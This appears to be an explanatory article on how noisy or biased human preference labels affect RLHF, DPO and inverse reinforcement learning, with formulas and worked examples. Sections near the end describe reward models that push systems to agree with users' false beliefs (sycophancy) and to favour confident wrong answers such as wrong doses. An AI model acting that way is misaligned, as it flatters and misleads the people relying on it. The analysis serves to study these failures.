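# How noise in human demonstrations and comparisons affects what AI systems learn

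## How human demonstrations and comparisons become a training objective

Developers often cannot specify what they want an AI system to do in a form that a computer can optimise. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, for example. So developers get the objective from people, mostly through demonstrations or comparisons. In a demonstration, a person performs the task, for instance by writing an answer or steering a robot arm, and the record serves as an example to copy or as evidence of what the person wanted. In a comparison, a person picks the better of two outputs. The people who do this work, often contractors, are called annotators. Their records contain mistakes, inconsistency and disagreement, and researchers tend to call all of these "noise". It is an open question how much damage a small amount of noise does, partly because it is hard to define what counts as a small or large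 amount of either.

The best-known method for using comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives any output a score intended to predict human preference, and then train the system to score highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They were motivated by tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, OpenAI's precursor to ChatGPT, which learned from demonstrations first and comparisons second. That sequence became standard and is now one part of a longer process. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that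 text from stronger AI models has largely displaced human-written demonstrations in training chat assistants, while leading laboratories still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage.

### From one comparison to a trained policy

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, follow one comparison from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback on chatbots. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another answers that the president is Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and adds that political positions change and the user should check recent sources. The annotator prefers the second answer.

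Interfaces for collecting comparisons vary. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors two video clips, each a second or two long, and let them pick one, call it a tie, or decline to compare. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine answers at once, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Other interfaces offer a scale of five or eight steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce these to a plain A or B before training. The resulting data doesn't show how strongly the annotator preferred an answer, or why.

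To get from choices to scores, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Give each answer a hidden score, its reward *r*. The chance that a person prefers A to B then depends only on the gap between the scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The Elo ratings of chess players work the same way. Adding ten points to every score does not change these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward.

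The Bradley-Terry model already allows for some error, since an answer that scores two points higher should still lose 12% of the time. But the predicted error rate approaches zero as the choice becomes obvious, whereas a tired annotator can hit the wrong key even on an easy pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which keeps the predicted chance of choosing the worse answer from falling below 5%.

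The reward model itself is usually a language model whose final layer now produces a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this quantity over all pairs:

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

For the South African pair, one training step raises the score of the Ramaphosa answer and lowers the score of the Zuma answer. The size of the change depends on the current scores. It is near zero if the model already scores Ramaphosa far higher, and near its maximum if the model scores Zuma far higher. Pairs whose labels contradict the model therefore have the largest effect. Some of these labels correct a real fault in the model and others are misclicks, but the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

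A comparison records which answer the annotator preferred, but not why. The preferred answer may be correct, but also longer and more cautious. In Liu and colleagues' simple case, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, and fitting it amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers. Every feature that differs gets some of the credit. Over many pairs, the longer answer isn't always the correct one, so the regression can separate the effects of length and correctness. Length then keeps a positive weight only if annotators really do tend to prefer longer answers.

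The last step trains the policy, the rule by which a system chooses its outputs. For a language model, that is the probability it gives to each possible answer *y* to a prompt *x*. Developers look for the policy π that earns the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model π_ref:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \tau \, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and τ sets the price of moving. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit overoptimization, which is training against a learned reward past the point where the true objective begins to fall. The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

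$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}$$

That exponential also applies to scoring errors. If τ is 1, an answer that the reward model scores 0.2 too high becomes about 1.2 times as likely, relative to other answers, as it should be. If τ is 0.1, the same error makes it more than seven times as likely.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shorter route by turning this equation round. If rewards determine the best policy, then one can read the rewards off the policy: up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of an answer is τ times the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The extra term cancels whenever two answers to the same prompt meet. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that applies to the policy directly, where *w* marks the winning answer and *l* the losing one:

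$$-\log \sigma\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each training step makes the Ramaphosa answer more likely relative to the Zuma answer, and the step is again largest where the model's ranking of the answers contradicts the label. DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption about how people choose between answers.

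### From one demonstration to a copy or an inferred goal

When an annotator writes the answer herself, the simplest way to use it is behaviour cloning, also called imitation learning, which trains the system to reproduce what she did. For language models this is usually called supervised fine-tuning, and the model learns to predict her answer word by word. InstructGPT's training began with demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts.

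Cloning reproduces the mistakes in demonstrations along with everything else. If one demonstration in twenty names the wrong president, a perfect clone will also name the wrong president one time in twenty. Rafailov and colleagues argue that a good model should learn that a common misconception exists, but should certainly not assert it in half of its answers because half of all people believe it. Robots have a further problem, because a small copying error can put the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, and the errors can grow from there.

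Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is less direct. It infers the reward the demonstrator was pursuing, and a system can then pursue that reward by its own means. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, illustrate this with a small navigation task in which a path to a goal runs past a rug. A person who demonstrates the way around the rug reveals that she wants to reach the goal and would rather keep off the rug.

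To draw that inference, an algorithm needs a model of how people act on their goals. The usual choice treats the person as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she picks better actions with higher probability but sometimes slips:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

The sum runs over everything she could have done. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, the rationality parameter β ranges from zero, where choice is completely random, towards infinity, where the person always takes the best option. (Some papers use a temperature instead, which is high where β is low.) With two options and β equal to 1, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry formula. Jeon and colleagues treat comparisons and demonstrations as the same kind of choice: the annotator chooses between two outputs on a screen, and the demonstrator chooses from every path she could have walked.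 They add that the demonstrator's choice is riskier to interpret because nobody observes her list of options. If she never knew about a shortcut behind the sofa, an algorithm that includes it among her options will infer that she dislikes it.

IRL then uses the formula to infer rewards from choices. Suppose there are only two paths, and the person takes the detour on 88 mornings out of 100. If β is 1, the detour must be worth about two points more to her than crossing the rug, but if β is 2, it is worth only about one point more. Observing more mornings can't show which is right, because the formula depends only on the product of β and the reward.

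The Boltzmann model is convenient and has some theoretical support. It can be derived as the most noncommittal distribution that fits certain facts about observed behaviour, or by assuming that people must spend effort to find their best option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* still considers other models of noisy choice equally plausible. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that Boltzmann rationality describes someone who fails to optimise fully, not someone who is still learning. It does not fit, for example, a newcomer who crosses the rug all week because she has not yet noticed the posted request to keep off it.

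### Four kinds of noise

Imagine a canteen that asks its guests to taste two soups, A and B, and press a button for the better one.

When a guest who prefers A presses B by accident, the slip is random and unrelated to the soup. Over thousands of guests, such slips make the tally less clear without favoring either pot.

Now suppose the kitchen always serves B hotter, and heat makes a thin soup taste richer. Guests press B for a reason unrelated to the recipe, and they all err in the same direction. This error is systematic, so asking ten thousand more guests only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that surface wording and order of presentation can sway annotators in this way, and that a model should not learn these features.

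A guest may press A on Monday and B on Thursday. She may have a weak preference and choose A on three days out of four, in which case her wavering carries information, or she may have no preference and have pressed a button because someone asked her to. Behavioural scientists call the second kind of answer a non-attitude, and the two kinds can't be distinguished from a single visit.

Finally, guests disagree with each other. One loves chilli and another cannot stand it; each gives the same answer every day, and neither is wrong. Two other guests may disagree only because one takes "better" to mean tastier and the other takes it to mean healthier. A clearer question would resolve their disagreement, but not the one about chilli. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the word "helpful" causes this second kind of disagreement in AI training, since one annotator may read it as informative, another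 as emotionally supportive and another as actionable.

All of this looks the same in the data, where someone chose B when A was expected. A standard Bradley-Terry fit assumes one shared set of scores, so it treats every departure from the shared ranking as random error. Some researchers give each annotator a separate β to allow for careful and careless people. Liu and colleagues object that a single number per person can't represent an annotator who is reliable on some prompts but not others. A separate β can also mistake different taste for carelessness, as it would with a guest who hates chilli among guests who love it.

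### What counts as small noise and a large effect

The most common measure of noise is the noise rate, the share of labels that differ from a reference judgment. The rate depends on the reference, which might be an expert, a majority vote or, in simulated experiments, a "gold" reward model that stands in for true human preference. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, define noise against a gold reward model and describe three ways to produce it: flipping each label with a fixed probability, choosing between the answers by the logistic formula at some temperature, or adding a random error to each score before comparing. These methods give different data at the same noise rate. Flipping labels with a fixed probability mislabels obvious pairs as often as close ones, while the other two methods make most of their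 errors on close pairs, where a wrong label misstates the difference in quality least.

The size of the noise can also mean the distance between how people actually choose and how the training method assumes they choose. This distance can be zero even when many labels are wrong. Suppose the soups are close in quality and the guests follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. A quarter of them may press the button for the worse soup, but the method's assumption is still correct, and a large enough sample will recover the true gap in quality. Suppose instead that annotators label 980 of 1,000 comparisons of medical answers correctly, but all 20 errors favour confident answers that give a wrong dose, and only 25 of the comparisons depend on the dose. The noise rate is only 2%, but a reward model flexible enough to fit those 25 comparisons will rank the wrong dose above the right one. More labels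 of the same kind will not help. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) argue in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* that if a model of human choice cannot explain what people do even when the reward is known, no one can use it to infer the correct reward from behaviour alone.

"Effect" is also ambiguous. It can mean the error in the fitted reward, although some of that error is harmless. Rafailov and colleagues show that two rewards imply the same preferences and the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. "Effect" can also mean the order in which the reward ranks policies, that is, which of two systems it scores higher. Or it can mean how the trained system behaves. Gao and colleagues measure this as a win rate, the share of test prompts on which the gold reward model scores the trained system's answer above the starting model's.

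Whether small noise has a large effect depends on which kind of noise is paired with which kind of effect. In the rug example, if β is assumed to be 2 for a person whose true β is 1, the inferred gap between the paths is half its real size, which is a large error in the reward. The order of the paths is still right, so a robot that takes the best path behaves correctly. Using the same halved reward in the RLHF objective does change behaviour, because halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty τ.

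For the medical answers, by contrast, the average error in the reward over the 1,000 pairs may be tiny. But training shifts probability towards answers the reward overrates, so a system that is asked many questions about doses could end up far worse than you would expect from that average. A system that is never asked about doses would show no harm.

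## Mathematical results on comparisons: random flips and systematic errors

The easiest noise to analyse is a random flip. Let *p* be the chance that an annotator who never slips prefers answer A to answer B, and suppose that every label then flips with the same probability η, whatever the pair contains. A label favours A if the annotator preferred A and no flip happened, or if she preferred B and one did. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, write the observed probability as

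$$p_{\text{obs}} = (1-\eta)\,p + \eta\,(1-p)$$

Subtracting one half from both sides makes the effect easier to see:

$$p_{\text{obs}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\eta)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If 90% of careful judgments favour A and a quarter of all labels flip, 70% of the recorded labels favour A. At the same flip rate, a 60% preference is recorded as 55%. A stays ahead as long as the flip rate η is below one half. At one half the labels are random, and above it the ranking reverses. The same threshold appears in much older work on learning to classify examples. *Learning from Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1987) gave an algorithm for one important class of rules that works whenever fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

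### What flips do to the fitted reward

An ordinary reward model fits the observed probability, so its scores come out too close together. With 10% flips, a true reward gap of 1 shrinks to about 0.8 and a gap of 3 to about 1.8. *ROPO* (2024) contains the matching result for DPO. Flips move the learned preference probability toward one half by 2η times the true probability's distance from one half, so the shift is largest for the pairs people are surest about.

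Random flips can greatly shrink the reward gap for pairs on which annotators almost always agree. Suppose careful annotators would choose A over B 9,999 times in 10,000, which corresponds to a reward gap of 9.2. If 1% of labels flip at random, the fitted gap halves to 4.6, though A still scores higher than B. The same 1% barely changes the gap for a pair on which people split 60 to 40. Wang and colleagues also show that anyone who knows the flip rate η can recover the true gap exactly, which is the idea behind corrected loss functions.

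Because random flips shrink large score gaps proportionally more than small ones, the flipped labels no longer follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose A beats B by 1.5 points and B beats C by 1.5, so A beats C by 3. After 10% of the labels are flipped, the first two gaps look like 1.1 each, which would put A 2.2 points above C, but the direct comparison shows only 1.8. No single set of scores matches all three gaps, so the fitted scores can only approximate them.

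Predictions about pairs that nobody compared can be even more sensitive to noise. In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) consider essentially the following case. People choose A over C 99% of the time and B over C 98% of the time, and a model must infer how often they would choose A over B. If training noise leads one model to learn 99.99% for the first comparison and another to learn 98.01%, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a 99.5% chance of beating B in the first model and 50% in the second. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 96% for the higher figure, but their own equation gives 99.5%.) This sensitivity arises only when probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so the result has little bearing on ordinary close calls.

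### The price of random flips in labels

Flips weaken the signal by a factor of 1−2η but leave the scatter of the labels roughly as it was. The scatter of an average over *n* labels falls as 1/√*n*. To get back the original ratio of signal to scatter, developers need about

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\eta)^2}$$

times as many labels. That is 1.2 times as many at a flip rate of 5%, 4 times at 25%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

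Formal bounds support this. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) proves a bound on the error in the fitted parameters that grows in proportion to 1/(1−2η) and falls as 1/√*n*. In *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) get the same 1/(1−2η) factor when each annotator's label is deliberately flipped with a known probability to protect her privacy. They note that this factor matches a proven lower bound, so no method can avoid it.

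The rule assumes that flips are independent of each other and of the content, and that they happen at a single rate. The bounds also assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the developers already know, that the algorithm knows the flip rate, and that the training pairs cover the kinds of answers the final system will choose between. The rule describes close pairs. A pair that people would otherwise decide 95 to 5 needs very few clean labels, but a 25% flip rate multiplies that number by about 17 instead of 4, because clean labels on such a pair hardly vary.

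### A 5% error that does more harm than a 25% error

Systematic errors behave differently, and a small example is enough to show it. Take 1,000 pairs in which one answer is more confident than the other. The confident answer is also the correct one in 940 pairs and the wrong one in 60. Compare two kinds of annotator error:

| Errors in the labels | Labels that "prefer correctness" fits | Labels that "prefer confidence" fits |
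|---|---|---|
| Confidence takes annotators in on 50 of the 60 pairs, with no other errors (5% noise) | 95% | 99% |
| A random 25% of all labels flip | 75% | 72% |

With 5% noise the wrong rule fits better, and with 25% noise the right rule does.

The two rules pick different answers on only 60 of the 1,000 pairs, so the noise rate among those 60 determines which rule the labels favor. Random flips reverse a quarter of them, leaving about 45 correct labels and 15 wrong ones. The annotators who fall for confidence get 50 of the 60 wrong, a local noise rate of 83%. That is above the threshold of one half, even though the noise rate over the whole dataset is 5%.

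A reward model can give weight to both features instead of following only one of the two rules. With random flips, a logistic regression on confidence and correctness gives the right weights on average, which are zero for confidence and a positive number for correctness. With the systematic errors, both weights are positive, but the weight on confidence is larger. The model then scores a confident wrong answer about 1.6 points above a hesitant correct one, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of 50 to 10.

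Because of that gap, the last stage of training makes the confident wrong answer more likely relative to the hesitant correct one. With the penalty τ at 1, the best policy multiplies the ratio of their probabilities in the starting model by 5. With τ at 0.1, it multiplies that ratio by 5 to the tenth power, or nearly ten million.

Random flips can also cause problems here. With clean labels, correctness fits 6 percentage points more of the data than confidence does. With 25% of the labels flipped, the gap shrinks to 3 points. If confidence is much easier for a model to detect than correctness, a smaller gap makes the model more likely to rely on confidence instead.

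Theorists have studied worst-case errors, chosen by an adversary with unlimited computing power, since Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. When errors are random flips at any rate safely below one half, many learning algorithms can reach arbitrarily high accuracy. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) restates the classical result that under adversarial errors, the error rate essentially cannot fall below the noise rate. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* gives the exact limit for one adversarial model, malicious noise. No learner can guarantee an error rate of ε once the noise rate reaches ε/(1+ε), however many examples it collects. To guarantee 5% error, the noise rate must be below about 4.8%.

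Annotators who share a bias toward confident answers are not adversaries, but they can do similar damage. The error floor is modest, though. The rule "prefer confidence" picks the wrong answer in 60 of the 1,000 pairs, so 5% noise leads to 6% error, which is hardly any amplification by this measure. As with the wrong doses in the medical example, the effect is large only where the mislabelled cases come to matter.

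### When preference training still generalizes

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, ask how often a model trained on flipped labels will rank new pairs wrongly. They treat the model's internal representations of prompts as two clusters of points on a sphere. People prefer response X to response Y for prompts in one cluster, and Y to X for prompts in the other. The model is trained with DPO or one of several related methods for a limited number of steps, as is usually the case in practice.

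If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error on new pairs stays close to zero for any flip rate up to a little below one half. The safety margin below one half shrinks roughly as 1/√*n* as labels accumulate. For looser clusters, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2 (1-2\eta)^2}$$

where γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed. This is the earlier rule with an added charge for difficult data: halving γ costs another factor of four. Near a flip rate of one half the error climbs in a roughly straight line towards pure guessing.

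Im and Li tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, using statements that express or reject a trait of an AI persona. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates for a trait whose two groups of statements were far apart in the model's representation than for one whose groups were close together. The instruction-tuned version of the model separated the two groups better for both traits and stayed accurate under more noise, so robustness depends on the model as well as the labels.

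The theorem applies to responses of a single token, roughly a word, and concerns how many pairs the model ranks correctly, not what a trained system goes on to write. Im and Li remark, without proof, that if each label has its own chance of flipping, the result should still hold with the average chance in place of η. That is plausible for the data they model, where each cluster is a tight group of similar points. It fails in the confidence example, where the average is 5% but the model still learns the wrong preference on the 60 pairs that matter. Their argument relies on a limit on how many labels are wrong, but when the data contains a small distinct group, the result also depends on which labels are wrong.

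### When the chance of a flip depends on the pair

Several recent papers therefore let the flip rate vary. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, keep the flip formula but give each pair of answers its own flip rate η. They model η as depending on the length of the answers, how predictable the text is to a language model, and how far apart the trained model scores the two answers.

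If the error rate on every pair is below one half, a flexible enough model with unlimited labels still gets every winner right. But some pairs now need more labels than others. Suppose annotators err on 40% of the 60 revealing pairs and on nothing else. The overall error rate is only 2.4% and the model still learns to favor correctness, but those 60 pairs need 25 times as many labels to reach the same certainty as they would without errors. A developer who plans from the overall rate would expect to need about 10% more.

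Xu and colleagues tested the effect of such noise by reversing the labels on pairs chosen for their features. On one dataset of chatbot conversations, reversing 10% of labels cut the accuracy with which a small DPO-trained model ranked new pairs from 98.9% to 93.5%. The model's win rate against its own starting point fell much further, from 87% to 34%. On a second dataset, reversing 40% of labels lowered ranking accuracy to 52%, barely better than chance, yet the win rate was 64%, close to the 67% of the model trained without added flips. Ranking accuracy can evidently overstate or understate how well a model behaves. Xu and colleagues didn't test random flips at the same rates, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the damage came from the errors being tied to features.

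Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, compared feature-dependent noise with uniform flips, using simulated walking robots that learn from labelled pairs of movements. They built eight kinds of feature-dependent noise. One kind, for example, reverses the labels on pairs where the reward model's predictions are least certain. At a noise rate of 10%, the robots scored lower under feature-dependent noise than under uniform flips in 20 of 24 combinations of noise type and robot. Some gaps at higher rates were very large. With 40% noise on uncertain pairs, a two-legged "cheetah" scored 2, against 309 under uniform flips.

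Those results call for caution because scores varied a lot between the five runs of each experiment. The robots' training method was also designed to filter out uniform flips, so part of the difference comes from using that filter on errors it wasn't designed for.

Feature-dependent noise can also do much less harm than random noise. Li and colleagues had a small vision-language model compare images of a cart balancing a pole, and it got 45.8% of the comparisons wrong, close to guessing. The learner still did fairly well, with a return of −201 (higher is better), whereas uniform flips at the same rate gave −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images, where a wrong label does very little harm. Knowing that errors depend on the pair is therefore not enough to predict whether they will do more harm than random ones.

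### Whether more data or a richer model solves the problem

For random flips, enough labels and a large enough model would largely solve the problem, subject to the requirements given above.

Zhou and colleagues analyse targeted errors, in which an adversary inspects the dataset and sets the labels of a share α of the pairs. Their upper bound on the resulting loss of reward contains what they call a "non-vanishing bias term", which does not shrink as more labels are added. The term is proportional to α if the training pairs vary enough in every feature, and to √α otherwise, so a corrupted share of 1% may enter the bound as 0.1 instead of 0.01. The actual loss may be smaller than the bound.

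The same analysis suggests that the two kinds of noise can compound. To correct for random flips, the algorithm multiplies every label by 1/(1−2η), where η is the flip rate. If some labels were corrupted after the flips, this scales up the corruption too. At a flip rate of 25%, the bias term doubles.

Collecting more data does not remove a bias that annotators share, even a small one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a bias that moves a preference from 50% to 53%, which annotators might share because they work under the same conditions. The shift corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.12, but when τ is 0.05, it makes the odds of the favoured answer over the other eleven times what they were in the starting model.

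A richer model doesn't help either if it learns the bias more accurately. In the confidence example, a reward model that could detect only correctness would get the right answer, because correctness fits 95% of the labels, but one that can also detect confidence goes wrong. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) separates the error from having too small a network from the error from having too few labels, and finds that enlarging the network reduces the former but can increase the latter. A further term in its error bound, which enlarging the network does not remove, reflects inconsistency among triples of answers, like the gaps of 1.1, 1.1 and 1.8 above.

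*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) makes the favourable assumptions of infinite data and an unrestricted reward model. It studies prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and compares answers that agree with the user to answers that correct them. For each pair, it calculates the log odds that annotators choose the agreeing answer, then averages these over all pairs. If human preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when this average is positive. In that case, weak optimization for the learned reward makes the system agree with false beliefs more often than before.

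Because the average is over log-odds, the learned reward may not favour agreement even when annotators pick the agreeing answer most of the time. Suppose they pick it 60% of the time in nine pairs, but only 1% of the time in a tenth, where the agreement is outrageous. The tenth pair outweighs the other nine, so the learned reward favours correction. Under strong optimization the reverse can happen, since a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards may dominate even when correction scores better on average.

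Shapira and colleagues then used public reward models to score answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Sampling many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. They tested the effect of optimization but not the origin of the bias, because they didn't trace the reward models' scores back to the labels behind them.

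How much a given bias changes behaviour also depends on the starting model. If a reward multiplies the odds of agreeing with a false belief rather than correcting it by five, a model that initially endorsed the belief half of the time would end up endorsing it 83% of the time, while a model that started at 1% would end up at about 5%.

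## Mathematical results on demonstrations: inferring goals with a slightly wrong model of the person

Random errors in comparisons mostly shrink the fitted reward, while systematic errors can reverse it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has a further weakness because it assumes a model of how people act on their goals, usually Boltzmann rationality, and no one follows such a model exactly. Theorists disagree about whether a small gap between the model and the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward.

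### Behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a system can't drop the assumption and learn both a person's goals and her way of pursuing them from behaviour alone. They split a person into a reward, which is what she wants, and a "planner", which turns any reward into behaviour and so contains all her biases. The woman who walks around the rug may dislike treading on it and plan well. She may also love treading on it but always pick the worst option by her own reward. Or she may want nothing, and have a planner that produces the detour whatever the reward. Each pair of reward and planner predicts every step she will take, so watching her for longer rules out none of them.

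Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Putting a minus sign in front of both adds only a few symbols to the program, so the opposite goal is always about as simple as the true one. The explanation in which she wants nothing is probably simpler still, because a realistic account has to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation, but this is a conjecture. The simplicity results all assume a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

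A system can't avoid this problem by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, some reward that fits the person's behaviour gives it a loss at least half as large as the worst possible. People do infer each other's goals, and often agree about them, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about reasonable behaviour that they didn't learn from observation. An algorithm needs such assumptions too, and since they will never be exactly right, it matters how accurate they have to be.

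### A tiny difference in behaviour, a large error in the reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one. The discouraging theorem covers any task with continuous actions, any dataset and any model of the person. It states that there is always a demonstrator who differs from the model by as little as you like, but whose inferred reward is wrong by at least half the width of the whole range of candidate rewards. (The printed theorem gives a somewhat larger figure, but half the width is what the proof supports.)

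Their example is a single decision. A person picks a number *a* between 0 and 1, and her reward depends on a parameter θ:

$$r(a;\theta) = a^{\theta}(1-a)^{1-\theta}$$

If θ is near 1 she prefers high numbers, and if it is near 0 she prefers low ones. The algorithm assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational. It observes one choice, 0.99, and infers that θ is close to 1. (Hong and colleagues use a choice of exactly 1, where their formula gives the same reward for every θ, but 0.99 makes their point.)

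Now suppose that her true θ is close to 0, but she has a quirk: she chooses numbers in a tiny window around 0.99 about a billion times as often as the model predicts. If the window is a trillionth wide, she lands in it about once in 1,700 choices, so her behaviour as a whole is almost exactly what the model predicts, even though her probability density inside the window is enormous. If she chooses 0.99, anyone who knew about the quirk would infer that θ is near 0, but the algorithm infers that it is at the opposite end of the range.

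Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. The example depends on the quirk sitting exactly on the recorded action and on that action being the only data. If the algorithm had thousands of her choices, nearly all would fall outside the window, and together they would indicate a low θ. The example also requires continuous actions, because on a short list of options, a large spike on one would visibly change her overall behaviour.

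### A condition that keeps small errors small

The encouraging theorem bounds the average squared error in the reward parameters:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\!\left[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\right]$$

Here θ* is the true reward and θ̃ is the inferred one, π* is how the person acts, and π̃ is how the model predicts someone with her reward would act. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over her actions, of the logarithm of the ratio of the actual probability to the predicted one. The bound averages this divergence over the situations *s* she encounters.

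The constant *c* comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. It requires the logarithm of an action's probability, as a function of the reward parameter θ, to bend downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least *c*. The curve therefore has no second peak and no flat stretch.

The bound assumes enough data that sampling error can be ignored. The algorithm then chooses θ̃, the value at which the model best predicts the person's actions. Because the curve bends, the model's average log-probability is lower at the true θ* than at θ̃ by at least *c*/2 times the squared distance between them. This gap is at most the KL divergence, because the model at θ* falls short of the person's own probabilities by exactly that amount, and no model can predict her better than those do. So *c*/2 times the squared distance is at most the KL divergence, which is the theorem.

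This is less reassuring when *c* is small. In the rug example, with two paths and β equal to 1, the curvature is the probability of one path times the probability of the other. If the reward gap between the paths is at most 2, the factor 2/*c* is about 19. If the gap can be as large as 5, the factor is about 300. A small error in predicted behaviour therefore allows a much larger error in the reward when people nearly always choose the same way.

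The assumption can also fail in ordinary-looking tasks. Hong and colleagues give the example of a small grid in which the value of going up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ, so going up is the best move when θ is low or high, but not in between. The curve has two peaks, and a slight modelling error can move the best fit from one to the other.

They also bound the effects of two biases. One is a false belief about what actions lead to. The other is short-sightedness, which they model through the discount factor γ, so that a reward one step later counts only γ times as much. In both cases the KL divergence grows at most in proportion to the bias, but the constant is so large that the bound is of little use in realistic cases. In a task with five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the bound for a demonstrator who really discounts by 0.97 is 500, and a KL divergence anywhere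 near that would mean that the model had failed completely.

### Tests on grids and a landing game

Hong and colleagues' experiments are more informative here than the constants. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could walk past lava to a distant goal or settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1 point. Every move had a 30% chance of going astray. The algorithm had to infer how much the goal was worth. Some simulated people underestimated this chance, and others were short-sighted. As the bias grew, the error in the inferred value rose gradually with the KL divergence.

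The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward was the pad's horizontal position. Hong and colleagues simulated demonstrators who misjudged the engines and demonstrators who were still learning the game. They then collected play from 10 real people and trained a single policy to imitate all of it. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an algorithm that modeled them as skilled pilots inferred the wrong position for the pad. The error fell steadily as the researchers mixed more of the human policy into the assumed model.

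Two features of these tests favoured the method. The unknown reward was a single number, which leaves few ways to mistake a wrong reward for the right one. In the human test, the assumed model moved in a straight line towards the true policy, so the experiment couldn't test errors in more harmful directions.

### Different goals behind the same behaviour

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion, partly because they measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the ℓ² distance, which is the straight-line distance between parameters. This distance can be large between two rewards that rank all policies in the same order, such as a reward and 100 times that reward, and it can be small between two that rank them in opposite orders, such as a very small reward and its negative.

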